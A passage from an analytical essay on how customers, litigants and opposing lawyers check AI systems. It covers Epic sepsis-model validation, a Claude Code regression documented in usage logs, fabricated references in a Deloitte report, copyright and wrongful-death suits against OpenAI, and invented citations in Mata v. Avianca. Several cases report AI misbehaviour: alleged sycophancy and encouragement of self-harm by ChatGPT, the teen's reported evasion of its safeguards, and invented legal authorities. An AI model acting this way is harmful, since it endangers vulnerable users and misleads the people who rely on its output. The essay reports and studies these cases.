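Some independent hospitals may run the same models as the large systems and rely on the systems' tests, as in Olson's exploitation of the great by the small, but many use no predictive AI. In 2024, 63% of independent hospitals did not report using it, and another 22% used it without testing most of their models. The share that used models without testing most of them was almost the same among hospitals in systems, at 21%, but most of the remaining system hospitals had tested their models.

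In 2024, 82% of hospitals that used models reported testing at least a few of them for accuracy, and 15% did not know whether they had, so at most about 3% said they had not. Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8% in a year. These hospitals cannot dispute a developer's claims if they do not know who the developer is, though the increase may partly reflect a change in who answered the survey.

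Generative AI may widen the gap. Richwine and colleagues report that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, more than twice the rate of the year before. Only 29% of those hospitals had developed any of their generative tools themselves, compared with 55% for predictive models, and many of the 29% had probably adapted a commercial model. If testing a tool takes the same skills as building one, fewer hospitals will be able to test generative tools. Nong and colleagues recommended policies to connect poorer hospitals to outside testing capacity. In Olson's terms, this would lower the cost of checking for hospitals whose own benefit from it is less than the cost.

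### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compares Epic's figures for its tools with the results of outside tests. The usual measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), is the chance that the model will score a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis above a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

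The University of Michigan published its own test in 2021. Over 38,455 hospital stays, the model had an area under the curve of 0.63. At the alarm setting Michigan examined, the model flagged 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had it. Since 6.6% of the stays involved sepsis, these rates imply roughly 840 correct warnings, 1,700 missed cases and 6,100 false alarms.

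Later tests mostly agreed with Michigan. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies from 11 sites and found 0.65, and even the best site's 0.72 was below the bottom of Epic's range. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results from other outside tests ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Part of this spread comes from how testers count. A model that scores a patient every 15 minutes has many chances to raise the alarm during a stay, so it looks better when testers check whether it ever did so in time than when they check whether each score correctly predicted the next four hours. At Michigan, Epic's second model achieves 0.82 by the first method and 0.75 by the second. A vendor and a customer can therefore report different figures for the same model without either having made a mistake.

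The first model also had faults that a different way of counting would not fix. Wong and colleagues point out that its inputs included antibiotic orders. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so the model's predictions partly reflected what doctors already suspected. Its developers had also measured success against labels that were not based on clinical criteria, and the model transferred poorly between hospitals.

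Epic's second version, released in November 2022, addressed these points. It uses a more flexible type of model, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic trains it on each hospital's own data, using a standard clinical definition of sepsis. The changes match the published criticisms closely enough to suggest that the outside tests influenced Epic, though competition might have led Epic to improve the model anyway.

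The second version did better than the first at every site in the test by the four health systems, scoring between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. Epic had told the researchers to expect 0.83 to 0.86, so this time its claim roughly held. The new version still produces many false alarms. When the alarm was set to catch 60% of the patients who developed sepsis, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had it, about twice the share for the old version.

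The 60% figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the hospitals ignored scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient had no blood count yet, which excluded anyone who became septic in that hour without one. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases, so a model that catches 60% of the rest catches about 42% of the total. It may be unfair to count illnesses that patients already had on arrival as misses, but a manager who read only the 60% figure could expect more warnings than the model can give.

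Only some customers have switched to the improved version. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version in real time, while more than 100 organisations still used the first, nearly three years after its replacement came out and four years after Michigan's result. Those that switched have almost eight hospitals each on average, so they are mostly sizeable systems. Epic's counts don't show how large the others are, but the new version has to be trained on a hospital's own past patients, which takes data and staff that a small hospital may lack. The customers least able to find a fault in a shared model may therefore also be unable to use the vendor's repair.

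A few institutions carry the burden of testing Epic's products. Of the 22 outside studies that Patel and colleagues found, covering seven Epic tools, five used data from the University of Michigan, and most of the others came from university hospitals such as Duke, Stanford and Vanderbilt. Researchers there get publications from their tests, a benefit that an ordinary hospital would not receive. This probably explains why they shared results that another hospital might have kept for its own managers. In outside tests, Epic's index for spotting patients who are getting worse scored 0.79, almost the same as Epic's own 0.80, but its end-of-life index scored 0.76 against a claimed 0.89. Without these tests, a buyer could not have known which of Epic's two figures to trust.

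### Four customers test together

The 2026 sepsis study is also a rare published case of customers jointly testing a model they share. The four health systems agreed on one definition of sepsis and one method of analysis. Each then analyzed its own records and sent only the results to be combined, so no patient data left any of the systems. This meant they had to design the test only once. They had also already installed the model, so they were already collecting the scores they needed.

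Together they learned that hospitals need different alarm settings to get the same result, which none of them could have found alone. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to sound the alarm at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory could wait until 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. Epic's customers can rely on the study's finding that the second version beats the first, but each still has to run its own test to choose an alarm setting.

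The four systems resemble Olson's intermediate group. They probably found it easier to cooperate because their researchers work in a profession that rewards joint publications, and because a hospital in Cleveland does not compete with one in Oregon for patients. Two banks in the same city would have more reason to worry that a joint test would help a competitor. Even under these good conditions, the study appeared more than three years after Epic released the second version, when hundreds of hospitals were already using the model on patients.

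### A heavy user's logs

A faster example, involving generative AI, is Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and editing software with its Claude models. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, who leads AI work at the chipmaker AMD, complained on the tool's public GitHub page that Claude could no longer "be trusted to perform complex engineering", according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. Many users had made similar complaints, but this one included measurements. The same totals appear in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a longer write-up by benvanik (2026), a GitHub user whose projects include software for AMD's graphics chips.

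The analysis covers 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which the model reads or edits a file or runs a command. Grading the code itself would have taken experts months, so the analysis counts habits that a log records automatically, such as how often the model read files before changing them.

| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
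| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The user had also written a script to work around the problem, which detected phrases such as "good stopping point" and forced the model to continue. It fired 173 times in 17 days in March and, according to the write-up, would never have fired before then. That contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the user added each phrase after seeing the model misbehave in that way, so the list would naturally match March's failures better than January's.

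The other figures also need caution. Claude, the tool under suspicion, produced the analysis itself from the user's logs. Most of the January logs had disappeared, which left a baseline of two weeks. The user's work also changed during the period. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time, but by early March this had risen to between five and ten or more, spread over ten projects. An engineer who supervises ten sessions may interrupt them for different reasons than one who supervises two. The fall in reading before editing is harder to explain this way because it began in mid-February, before the expansion.

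Anthropic confirmed in late April that quality had dropped. Its report, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, attributes the drop to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it acts, to make it respond faster. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made the model keep discarding its earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for an hour. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt the quality of the code. By 20 April it had reversed or fixed all three.

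The two accounts only partly match. The logs end on 1 April, so they cannot reflect the third change, and they cover only the first week of the second. The first change fits the poor results of mid-March and supports the write-up's main suspicion, that the model was reasoning less. None of the three changes explains why the model had already begun to read fewer files in February. One possible cause is Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in Claude Code that month, since a new model may work differently. The customer had good evidence that something had changed but could not identify the cause, because it lay inside Anthropic's systems.

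It is also unclear how much this complaint contributed. Anthropic restored the higher reasoning setting on 7 April, six days after the logs end, and said it did so after feedback from customers. It thanked users who had sent reports or posted "specific, reproducible examples online", but named no one. By then it was hearing from many people. Fortune (2026) reports that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and that security professionals had warned about dangerous drops in code quality. The safest conclusion is that customers as a group caused the repair and that those with concrete evidence probably had more influence.

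Anthropic needed the help because its own use of the tool and its standard tests did not at first reproduce the problem. The March bug had passed human reviews, automated reviews and several layers of software tests. It appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, so people who left long engineering sessions open overnight were more likely to encounter it than the company's testers were. Two unrelated experiments inside the company also hid it.

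Every user, including a student with the cheapest subscription, got the same repairs as AMD. Anthropic also promised to run a wider set of tests before each change to the model's instructions and said that more of its staff would use the public version. Epic's customers, by contrast, had to install and train a new model before they gained anything. When a developer runs the product on its own servers or pushes out updates, a repair prompted by one customer's finding can reach all the others within days.

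benvanik, a heavy user, proposed that Anthropic disclose how much reasoning each answer had used, so that any customer could spot a cut. The same user also proposed a premium tier with guaranteed deep reasoning, which would protect only those who could pay for it. They are the same people who had been measuring the tool's quality for everyone else.

### A large client that did not check

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review, by the consultancy Deloitte, of an automated system that penalises jobseekers. The department had paid about 440,000 Australian dollars for it. Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague of his with a book she had never written. He found about 20 errors, including references to academic works that did not exist. The report also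 contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee and issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

In theory, this case easily met Olson's condition. The department had paid the whole price, would bear most of the embarrassment, and could have looked up a sample of the references in an afternoon. Deloitte, itself a large AI customer, had even more reason to check them because its reputation was at risk. Rudge had paid nothing and had little to gain, but he knew the field well enough to spot the false book with almost no effort.

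The condition treats the department and the firm as single people comparing a benefit with a cost. In practice an employee decides whether to look up a reference, and bears only a small part of the employer's loss. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* models the consequences with a worker who weighs the effort of checking against her own gain. She can also do the task herself, and redoes it if she finds an error in the AI's version. The employer's gain from success and loss from failure differ from hers, and the employer bears only part of the burden of her effort.

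The paper's illustrative values show how far the worker's and employer's interests can diverge, even when neither is careless or mistaken about how good the AI is. The worker gains 8 if the task succeeds and loses 6 if it fails, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12 and gives her effort 30% of the weight she does. She gets the task right 75% of the time, and the AI does so 65% of the time. Suppose doing the task herself takes effort worth 2.5 to her. If she hands it over and checks nothing, success becomes ten percentage points less likely, so she loses 1.4 on average (a tenth of the 14 points between success and failure). She saves 2.5 in effort, which leaves her 1.1 better off. The employer loses 2.6 from the extra failures and saves 0.75, which leaves it 1.85 worse off.

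Her interests and her employer's differ in the same way over checking. The AI is wrong 35% of the time. Catching all of those errors and redoing the tasks would be worth 2.8 to her on average and about 6.6 to her employer, before counting the effort of looking for them. A quick check that takes 0.1 of effort is worthwhile for her only if it catches more than 3.6% of the errors, but her employer would want it if it caught more than about 0.5%. If she is poor at spotting errors, many checks fall between those two figures, and she skips them even though her employer would want them done.

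The model also predicts that workers will change their behaviour suddenly. A worker does best by handing over either all tasks of a given kind or none, so a tiny difference can move her from one extreme to the other. Suppose a worker is poor at checking the AI's output and doing a task by hand costs her 1.3. When the AI is right 65% of the time, she does the work herself, because handing it over would cost her 1.4 in extra failures. If the AI improves to 67%, that cost drops to about 1.1, and she hands everything over unchecked. The employer is then about 1.7 worse off per task than before the AI improved, and a manager who had watched her work carefully for months would have had no warning.

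These values are invented, and real employees also care about their work and their colleagues' opinion of them. But the model helps explain how a consultancy with strong reasons to protect its reputation could send out a report with false references, and how a department could publish it. One remedy it suggests is to give the worker a larger share of the employer's stake. If the worker's reward for success rose from 8 to 20, the gap between success and failure would be as large for her as for her employer. Handing over the 2.5-cost task unchecked would then lose her 2.6 and save her 2.5, so she would no longer do it. But the bonus would be expensive, and the paper warns that stronger incentives do not always leave the employer better off.

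## Lawsuits that force AI developers to disclose how their models behave

Someone who sues an AI developer can look inside its systems, which the Claude Code user could not do with Anthropic's. In discovery, a stage of American lawsuits, each side can demand documents, data and sworn testimony from the other, and a judge can penalise a company that refuses. Few customers have contracts that give them this much access.

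### Who pays for the inquiry

A lawsuit against an AI company costs far more than most tests of a model, so whoever sues needs the prospect of a large private return. A newspaper publisher may have enough at stake to pay its own lawyers. An injured person rarely does, so American injury lawyers often work for a contingency fee. The lawyer covers the costs, keeps perhaps a third of any award, and gets nothing if the case fails.

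A lawyer who is paid a third of the award stops work early, as does a customer who gets only a third of the benefit from a test. She stops when another dollar of work would add less than three dollars to the expected award. But she makes the case possible for a family that could never have paid for it.

The facts then come out in stages. The plaintiff files a complaint, normally public, which sets out the allegations and whatever evidence the plaintiff could gather alone, such as tests of the model or a record of a conversation. If the judge does not dismiss the case, the plaintiff can obtain the company's internal records through discovery. Lawyers question the company's staff under oath, and experts for both sides analyse the data. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the facts are not seriously in dispute. Any remaining claims go to trial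 unless the parties settle. The public learns most from the complaint and from the briefs, rulings and testimony at the end. During discovery, a protective order usually limits who may see the company's records.

### The New York Times and memorised articles

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on 27 December 2023. Its main allegation is that OpenAI trained its chatbots on millions of Times articles and that the chatbots now compete with the paper (CJR, *The Times sued OpenAI. OpenAI says that isn't the whole story*, 2024). The Times wanted "billions of dollars" and the destruction of the models. In April 2025 the courts combined a dozen similar cases before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026). The other news plaintiffs include the Daily News, the Intercept and the magazine publisher Ziff Davis.

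The main legal question in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI is whether training on articles is fair use, which has little to do with whether a chatbot's answers are reliable. But the case also concerns whether GPT-4 repeats articles from its training text. A language model learns by predicting the next word of its training text, and it can memorise some passages well enough to repeat them. The Times attached to its complaint a hundred examples of GPT-4 continuing an article almost word for word when given the opening. The complaint also described false answers, including an invented Times article that linked orange juice to a type of cancer.

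*OpenAI accuses New York Times of 'not telling the full story'* (Metz, 2024) reports that OpenAI called the repetition a "rare bug". In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses the newspaper of manipulating its prompts to force the result, which it says real users do not do. Both sides could be right, because the hundred examples are good evidence that the model had stored the articles but don't show how often ordinary users receive such text, which only OpenAI's records of real conversations could settle.

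The publishers had a financial reason to find out how often ChatGPT recites newspaper articles. They assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). American law sets a normal minimum of 750 dollars in statutory damages for each infringed work, or 8.1 billion dollars for all of them. OpenAI disputes who owns many of the articles, whether the publishers registered them properly, and whether damages should be counted per article. But even if only one work in a hundred counted, the minimum would be 81 million dollars. The Times has spent more than 28 million dollars fighting AI companies, including in a separate suit against the AI search company Perplexity (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*), and no ordinary user would spend even a thousandth of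 that to learn how often ChatGPT recites articles.

### What the publishers' experts could inspect

The publishers first wanted to search OpenAI's training data. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no efficient way to run the searches itself, so the court ordered a "sandbox", a tightly controlled room in San Francisco where the publishers' lawyers and experts could search the data on laptops that OpenAI supplied. In a July motion for penalties against OpenAI, the publishers complain of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say that OpenAI's engineers erased their programs and search results from one machine in November 2024. OpenAI replies that the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, that the change wiped only the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the newspaper only had to run its searches again.

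The fight over users' conversations took longer. The two sides describe its beginning differently, but the quantities in dispute were roughly these:

| ChatGPT conversations | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | The Times demanded them in May 2025, according to OpenAI |
| 120 million | The publishers asked for a sample of this size, covering December 2022 to November 2024 |
| 20 million | OpenAI proposed this smaller sample, then resisted handing it over; the court ordered it to do so in November 2025 |
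| 88 million | The court ordered OpenAI to produce these older conversations in March 2026 |

OpenAI objected mainly on privacy grounds. In its appeal, OpenAI (2025) said the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with their claims about ChatGPT's output, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. Users who had asked ChatGPT about their health or marriage were not parties to the lawsuit and had no say in it. But the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, found that OpenAI had not explained how handing over the conversations would endanger users' privacy when a protective order was already in place, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). Judge Stein upheld her order in January 2026.

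By then OpenAI had delivered the sample, but an AI tool had blacked out 19 billion items in it, roughly a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result unusable. A more readable version arrived on 22 January, a week before the parties had to finish gathering facts.

The publishers allege that this delay was unnecessary. They say an OpenAI representative disclosed under questioning in January and April 2026 that the company already had 78 million conversations from which it had removed identifying details by June 2023. OpenAI had collected them for Project Giraffe, an internal effort to deal with models that repeat copyrighted text, and had built search tools and a filter for the project. Yet the same representative had told the court in May 2025 that OpenAI had no way to search a large set of conversations for particular content and would have to design one.

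OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false". In May 2026 it told the publishers that they had been able to inspect the 78 million conversations for over a year. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), OpenAI also says that it has spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on discovery, and that the publishers want penalties to avoid proving their case.

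The existence of Project Giraffe may matter more to other users than who is right about the delay. OpenAI had been checking this behaviour itself, both before and after the Times sued. The publishers' lawyers obtained the results through discovery. Their motion refers to the tests repeatedly, but the descriptions of what OpenAI looked for and found are redacted, so the public knows only that the tests exist.

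### Twenty-four copies in 20 million conversations

The dispute did produce one public number. OpenAI's expert found 24 instances of word-for-word reproduction in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), an item from a website that tracks copyright suits against AI companies. At that rate, 1.2 per million, if a billion people each had one conversation a week, about 1,200 of them would receive copied text each week. OpenAI also says the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates.

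The publishers say the sample is skewed. OpenAI replaced more than 1.7 million of the conversations they had selected, some because it had deleted the originals and others because of a processing error. These replacements alone can hardly overturn the result. For the true rate to be ten times higher, the replaced conversations, nearly a tenth of the sample, would have had to contain copied text at around a hundred times the rate of the rest. The publishers have a better argument, which is that OpenAI had deleted billions of other conversations, many at users' request, before they could be sampled. Someone who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be more likely than most to delete those conversations.

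The number also counts only exact copies. The publishers object as well to answers that draw on articles ChatGPT fetches from the web as it replies, and they say the replacements left too few of these answers in the sample. The number may not describe the early product either. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the 88 million older conversations were generated before OpenAI installed its filter against repeated text. If a search of those conversations found more copying, "rare bug" would fairly describe the product only after OpenAI added the filter.

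Even so, the count supports OpenAI on the point the complaint left open. The model had memorised articles, but ordinary users seldom saw them. Neither side could have established both facts without the other's evidence, because the Times had no access to the logs and OpenAI did not want to publicise the hundred examples.

An expert paid by a litigant is independent of the developer but has their own interests, and each side has reason to expose the interests of the other side's experts. In September 2026, OpenAI told a court that the plaintiffs' lawyers had funded one of the key studies they cited and had not disclosed the funding. The judge granted OpenAI's motion to strike, and the plaintiffs withdrew the study.

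The same month, the court unsealed internal messages in which a Microsoft director called the use of news articles "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions", according to Law360's *'Astonishing Theft'*. Katz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'* that employees at both companies privately warned that their products could replace journalism. Such remarks may help the publishers prove economic harm, but they reveal almost nothing about how the models behave.

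### Families who sue over harm to users

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. His phone contained months of conversations with ChatGPT, so they started with the kind of evidence that the Times had to fight for. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information that helped him harm himself. By their count, it mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, but that the company never ended the conversations.

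On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a statement acknowledging that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, as parts of the model's safety training degrade. Researchers had already seen this weakness in language models, but OpenAI had now confirmed it for a product with hundreds of millions of users. A parent, or a school choosing a chatbot, could act on that without waiting for a verdict. Two months later, the company estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. No outside tester could have produced this estimate. OpenAI did not attribute it to the lawsuit, though publicity around the case had given the company a reason to show that it was studying the problem.

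In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that it had caused Adam's death. It said he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and he had got around its safeguards in breach of its terms of use. It also said the parents had quoted selectively, and it gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. The two sets of counts can both be true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline in many replies and do damage in others. But the public cannot judge which replies were typical without access to the transcripts.

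Plaintiffs also face discovery requests. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended their son's memorial, along with videos and photographs of it. A company may have legitimate reasons to look for other causes of a death, but such a request could discourage other families from suing.

### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They coordinated, but each filed a separate suit in a court of their own state. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice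 and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about these risks in breach of state consumer protection laws.

These complaints have revealed little about ChatGPT that was not already public. Private suits had made most of the same allegations, and OpenAI had withdrawn an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. But the states raise a different legal question. The Raines have to connect ChatGPT's replies to one death, while a state that alleges deception has to compare what OpenAI told the public about safety with what it knew. That makes the company's internal safety tests and incident reports central to the case. If the suits survive, their discovery could therefore be more useful to other users than anything in the copyright case. Federal agencies can also demand documents of this kind without suing.

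OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company has added protections for younger users, such as parental controls and reminders to take a break, and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the company also said that many rival products lack such protections and that no system can be perfect. OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August.

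An attorney general has no personal loss to recover, but a suit can bring in money, and a popular one helps an official who has to win elections. The eight states suing OpenAI seek civil penalties and damages, and they sued after Meta agreed to pay 18 billion dollars to settle claims over children's safety, as Levy (2026) notes in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. The group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023. The other states can wait to see what these eight find. If they do, they will be free riding on the eight, much as customers would on one another.

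Some of the states' demands go well beyond the injuries they describe. The states want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. OpenAI would then have to provide evidence for a safety claim before it acted, instead of an injured person having to disprove the claim afterwards. This is a lot to ask of a consumer protection statute, and a judge may well leave the matter to legislators.

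### Shareholders who sue over statements about AI

Investors check a different set of claims. Shareholders can sue for their losses when a company exaggerates its AI and the share price falls after the truth comes out. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy that tracks these class actions with Stanford Law School, counted 7 AI-related cases in 2023, 15 in 2024, and 12 in the first half of 2025.

American securities law deals with free riding among shareholders in a way that fits Mancur Olson's theory of collective action. The judge presumes that the investor with the largest financial interest should lead the case. If the case succeeds, the lawyers' fee comes out of the common award, so all shareholders who collect contribute in proportion to what they receive.

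Since 1995, federal law has normally frozen discovery in securities suits until the judge decides whether to dismiss, so shareholders must first make a convincing case from public statements, financial results and the accounts of former employees. Upstart, a lending company, told investors that its AI model for judging borrowers coped well with changes in the economy. When interest rates rose in 2022, shareholders got a test of the model without having to pay for one. Upstart's business shrank and its shares collapsed. In 2023 a judge in Ohio let part of the resulting suit go ahead.

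Most shareholder suits over AI concern what a company told investors about its products and earnings, and few reveal how a model behaves. In June 2025 shareholders sued Apple, alleging that it had advertised new AI features for its assistant Siri without having a working prototype. If the allegation is true, the advertising also misled people who bought the phone. But shareholders cannot recover damages for a false safety claim that never affects the share price, even if many users rely on it.

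### Where disclosure stops

A protective order lets the other side's lawyers and experts read a company's records, but only for use in the case. OpenAI says its access controls prevent the Times from copying or printing conversations that are not directly relevant. So although the Times paid to obtain the 20 million conversations, its reporters cannot search them for stories about how people use ChatGPT.

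Evidence that reaches a judge is easier for outsiders to see, but the parties can ask to seal it. In October 2026 both sides filed long briefs on whether OpenAI should win or lose without a trial, and the public received redacted versions. One passage of PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) shows what an unredacted version might contain. The publishers say the defendants' own experts admit that the models did not need news articles to generalise, meaning to handle text unlike their training data. A developer choosing what to train on would want to see the evidence for that statement.

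Outsiders can ask a judge to unseal court papers, but they have to pay for the request. In September 2026, Bloomberg Industry Group, which sells legal news, asked for a version of the Times's complaint to be unsealed. Microsoft objected but the publishers did not, according to PayAuthors' *Bloomberg Industry Group asks to intervene in the New York Times case* (2026). Unlike most people who want to read the documents, Bloomberg can make money from them through its subscribers.

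Most civil cases end in a settlement, often before the evidence reaches a courtroom. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, agreed to settle with several families, including the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide. They did not disclose the terms. The families may have had good reasons to accept, but a trial would have tested their account of the chatbot in public. Class settlements are more open because a judge has to approve them. Anthropic's agreement to pay authors 1.5 billion dollars for training on pirated books is public, but it also avoided a trial.

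Many users cannot take their claims to a public court. OpenAI's terms for American consumers have long required arbitration for most disputes, a private procedure with limited discovery and no public record, and have barred class actions. Users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account, but few are likely to do so before something goes wrong. State attorneys general have not agreed to these terms, which is another reason their cases may reveal more than a user's own claim could.

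People are also unlikely to sue over a small harm, such as being told the wrong opening date for Bob Marley's museum. If an AI system costs ten million people a dollar each, a lawyer who works for a third of the award can earn at most about 3.3 million dollars, even if she brings all ten million into one case and wins the full amount. The Times has spent more than eight times that on litigation. Claims over false answers are also hard to combine into a class action, because people ask different questions and rely on the replies in different ways.

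### The tobacco companies' documents

Lawsuits against cigarette companies show how discovery can help people who were never part of a case. For four decades, smokers who sued almost always lost or gave up. The companies made each case so expensive that few plaintiffs could continue, and protective orders kept later plaintiffs from seeing much of what earlier plaintiffs' lawyers had found. Even a lung cancer claim was worth too little to pay for an inquiry into the whole industry.

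In 1994 the state of Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota together sued tobacco companies to recover what smoking had added to the medical bills of a large population. Their lawyers worked for a contingency fee. They obtained about 35 million pages of internal records and fought the companies over tens of thousands of documents that the companies claimed were confidential legal advice. The case went to trial in 1998 and settled for more than 6 billion dollars just before the jury was due to decide it.

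In its 1998 settlement with the tobacco companies, Minnesota insisted that they open their records to the public at depositories in Minneapolis and England. Without that condition, the public could easily have learned little from the case, as it does from most settlements. Later that year, a national settlement with 46 states required the companies to put documents online. The University of California, San Francisco, now maintains a searchable archive of more than 14 million documents.

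The records let outsiders compare the companies' claims with the companies' own research. In April 1994 the heads of the largest tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. A lawyer for one of those companies had written in 1963 that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". That memo was first made public by a leak, but the archive supplied millions of related documents. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, drew on them when she found that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

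The tobacco precedent fits AI imperfectly. A memo from 1963 was still useful in 1998 because cigarettes had changed little. The sample of ChatGPT conversations ends in November 2024, and OpenAI had replaced the models behind it by the time the parties argued over it in court. Conversations with users also contain secrets that a tobacco company's memos did not, so an open archive could hardly include them. It could include safety tests, incident reports and measurements such as those from Project Giraffe. Even after a model was gone, these records would show how closely the developer's public claims had matched what it knew privately.

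A private plaintiff who insists on publishing the defendant's documents usually has to accept a smaller settlement, because the defendant will pay more to keep them secret. A state can more easily justify that trade, since its residents benefit from both the money and the publication. State attorneys general made the trade again in 2021, when the consultancy McKinsey paid more than 570 million dollars to settle claims over its advice to opioid makers and had to release tens of thousands of documents for a public archive. The eight states suing OpenAI could also ask for documents to be released as part of a settlement.

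## Opposing lawyers who check AI-written court papers

Lawyers also check AI output in ordinary lawsuits that have nothing to do with AI companies. Language models sometimes invent court decisions, with plausible names and page references, and people who draft court papers with AI sometimes file them. A lawyer may need only a few minutes to discover that the other side's best precedent does not exist, and showing this immediately damages the other side's case. Few other AI errors are as easy to find and as useful to the person who finds them, so if a concentrated stake leads anyone to check AI output, it should lead opposing lawyers to do so.

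### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. On 1 March 2023, his lawyers replied with a brief that cited several decisions in his favour. Steven Schwartz had researched it with ChatGPT, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it after reading it for style. Judge P. Kevin Castel's sanctions opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) describes what happened next.

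On 15 March Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions, and listed seven by name. Castel also searched and could not find several. In April he ordered LoDuca to produce nine of the decisions. LoDuca filed what he presented as copies or excerpts of eight, and said he could not find the ninth. ChatGPT had invented at least six of the decisions.

The excerpts showed that the cases were invented. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* begins as a claim over one man's death and then becomes another man's complaint that the airline had not let him board. Its citation, 925 F.3d 1339, refers to page 1339 in volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, where a different case appears. The clerk of the court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that the decision was not genuine.

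After a hearing in June, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, mainly because they had stood by the opinions after Avianca questioned them.

Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it. He told the court he had assumed it was unpublished or hard to get. Avianca's lawyers could not find it either, but they concluded that it did not exist, perhaps because they did not want it to be real.

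*Mata* made the problem famous, but it was not the first case. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database, lists an Australian decision from the previous month in which a man without a lawyer had cited fictitious authorities. Many later cases have followed the same course as *Mata*. An opponent tells the court about the fictitious citations in a letter or brief, and the judge issues an order to show cause, which requires the filer to explain why he should not be penalized. The judge may then fine the filer, make him pay the opponent's legal fees, or, if he is a lawyer, refer him to the bar for discipline.

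### Why opponents look, and why they sometimes don't

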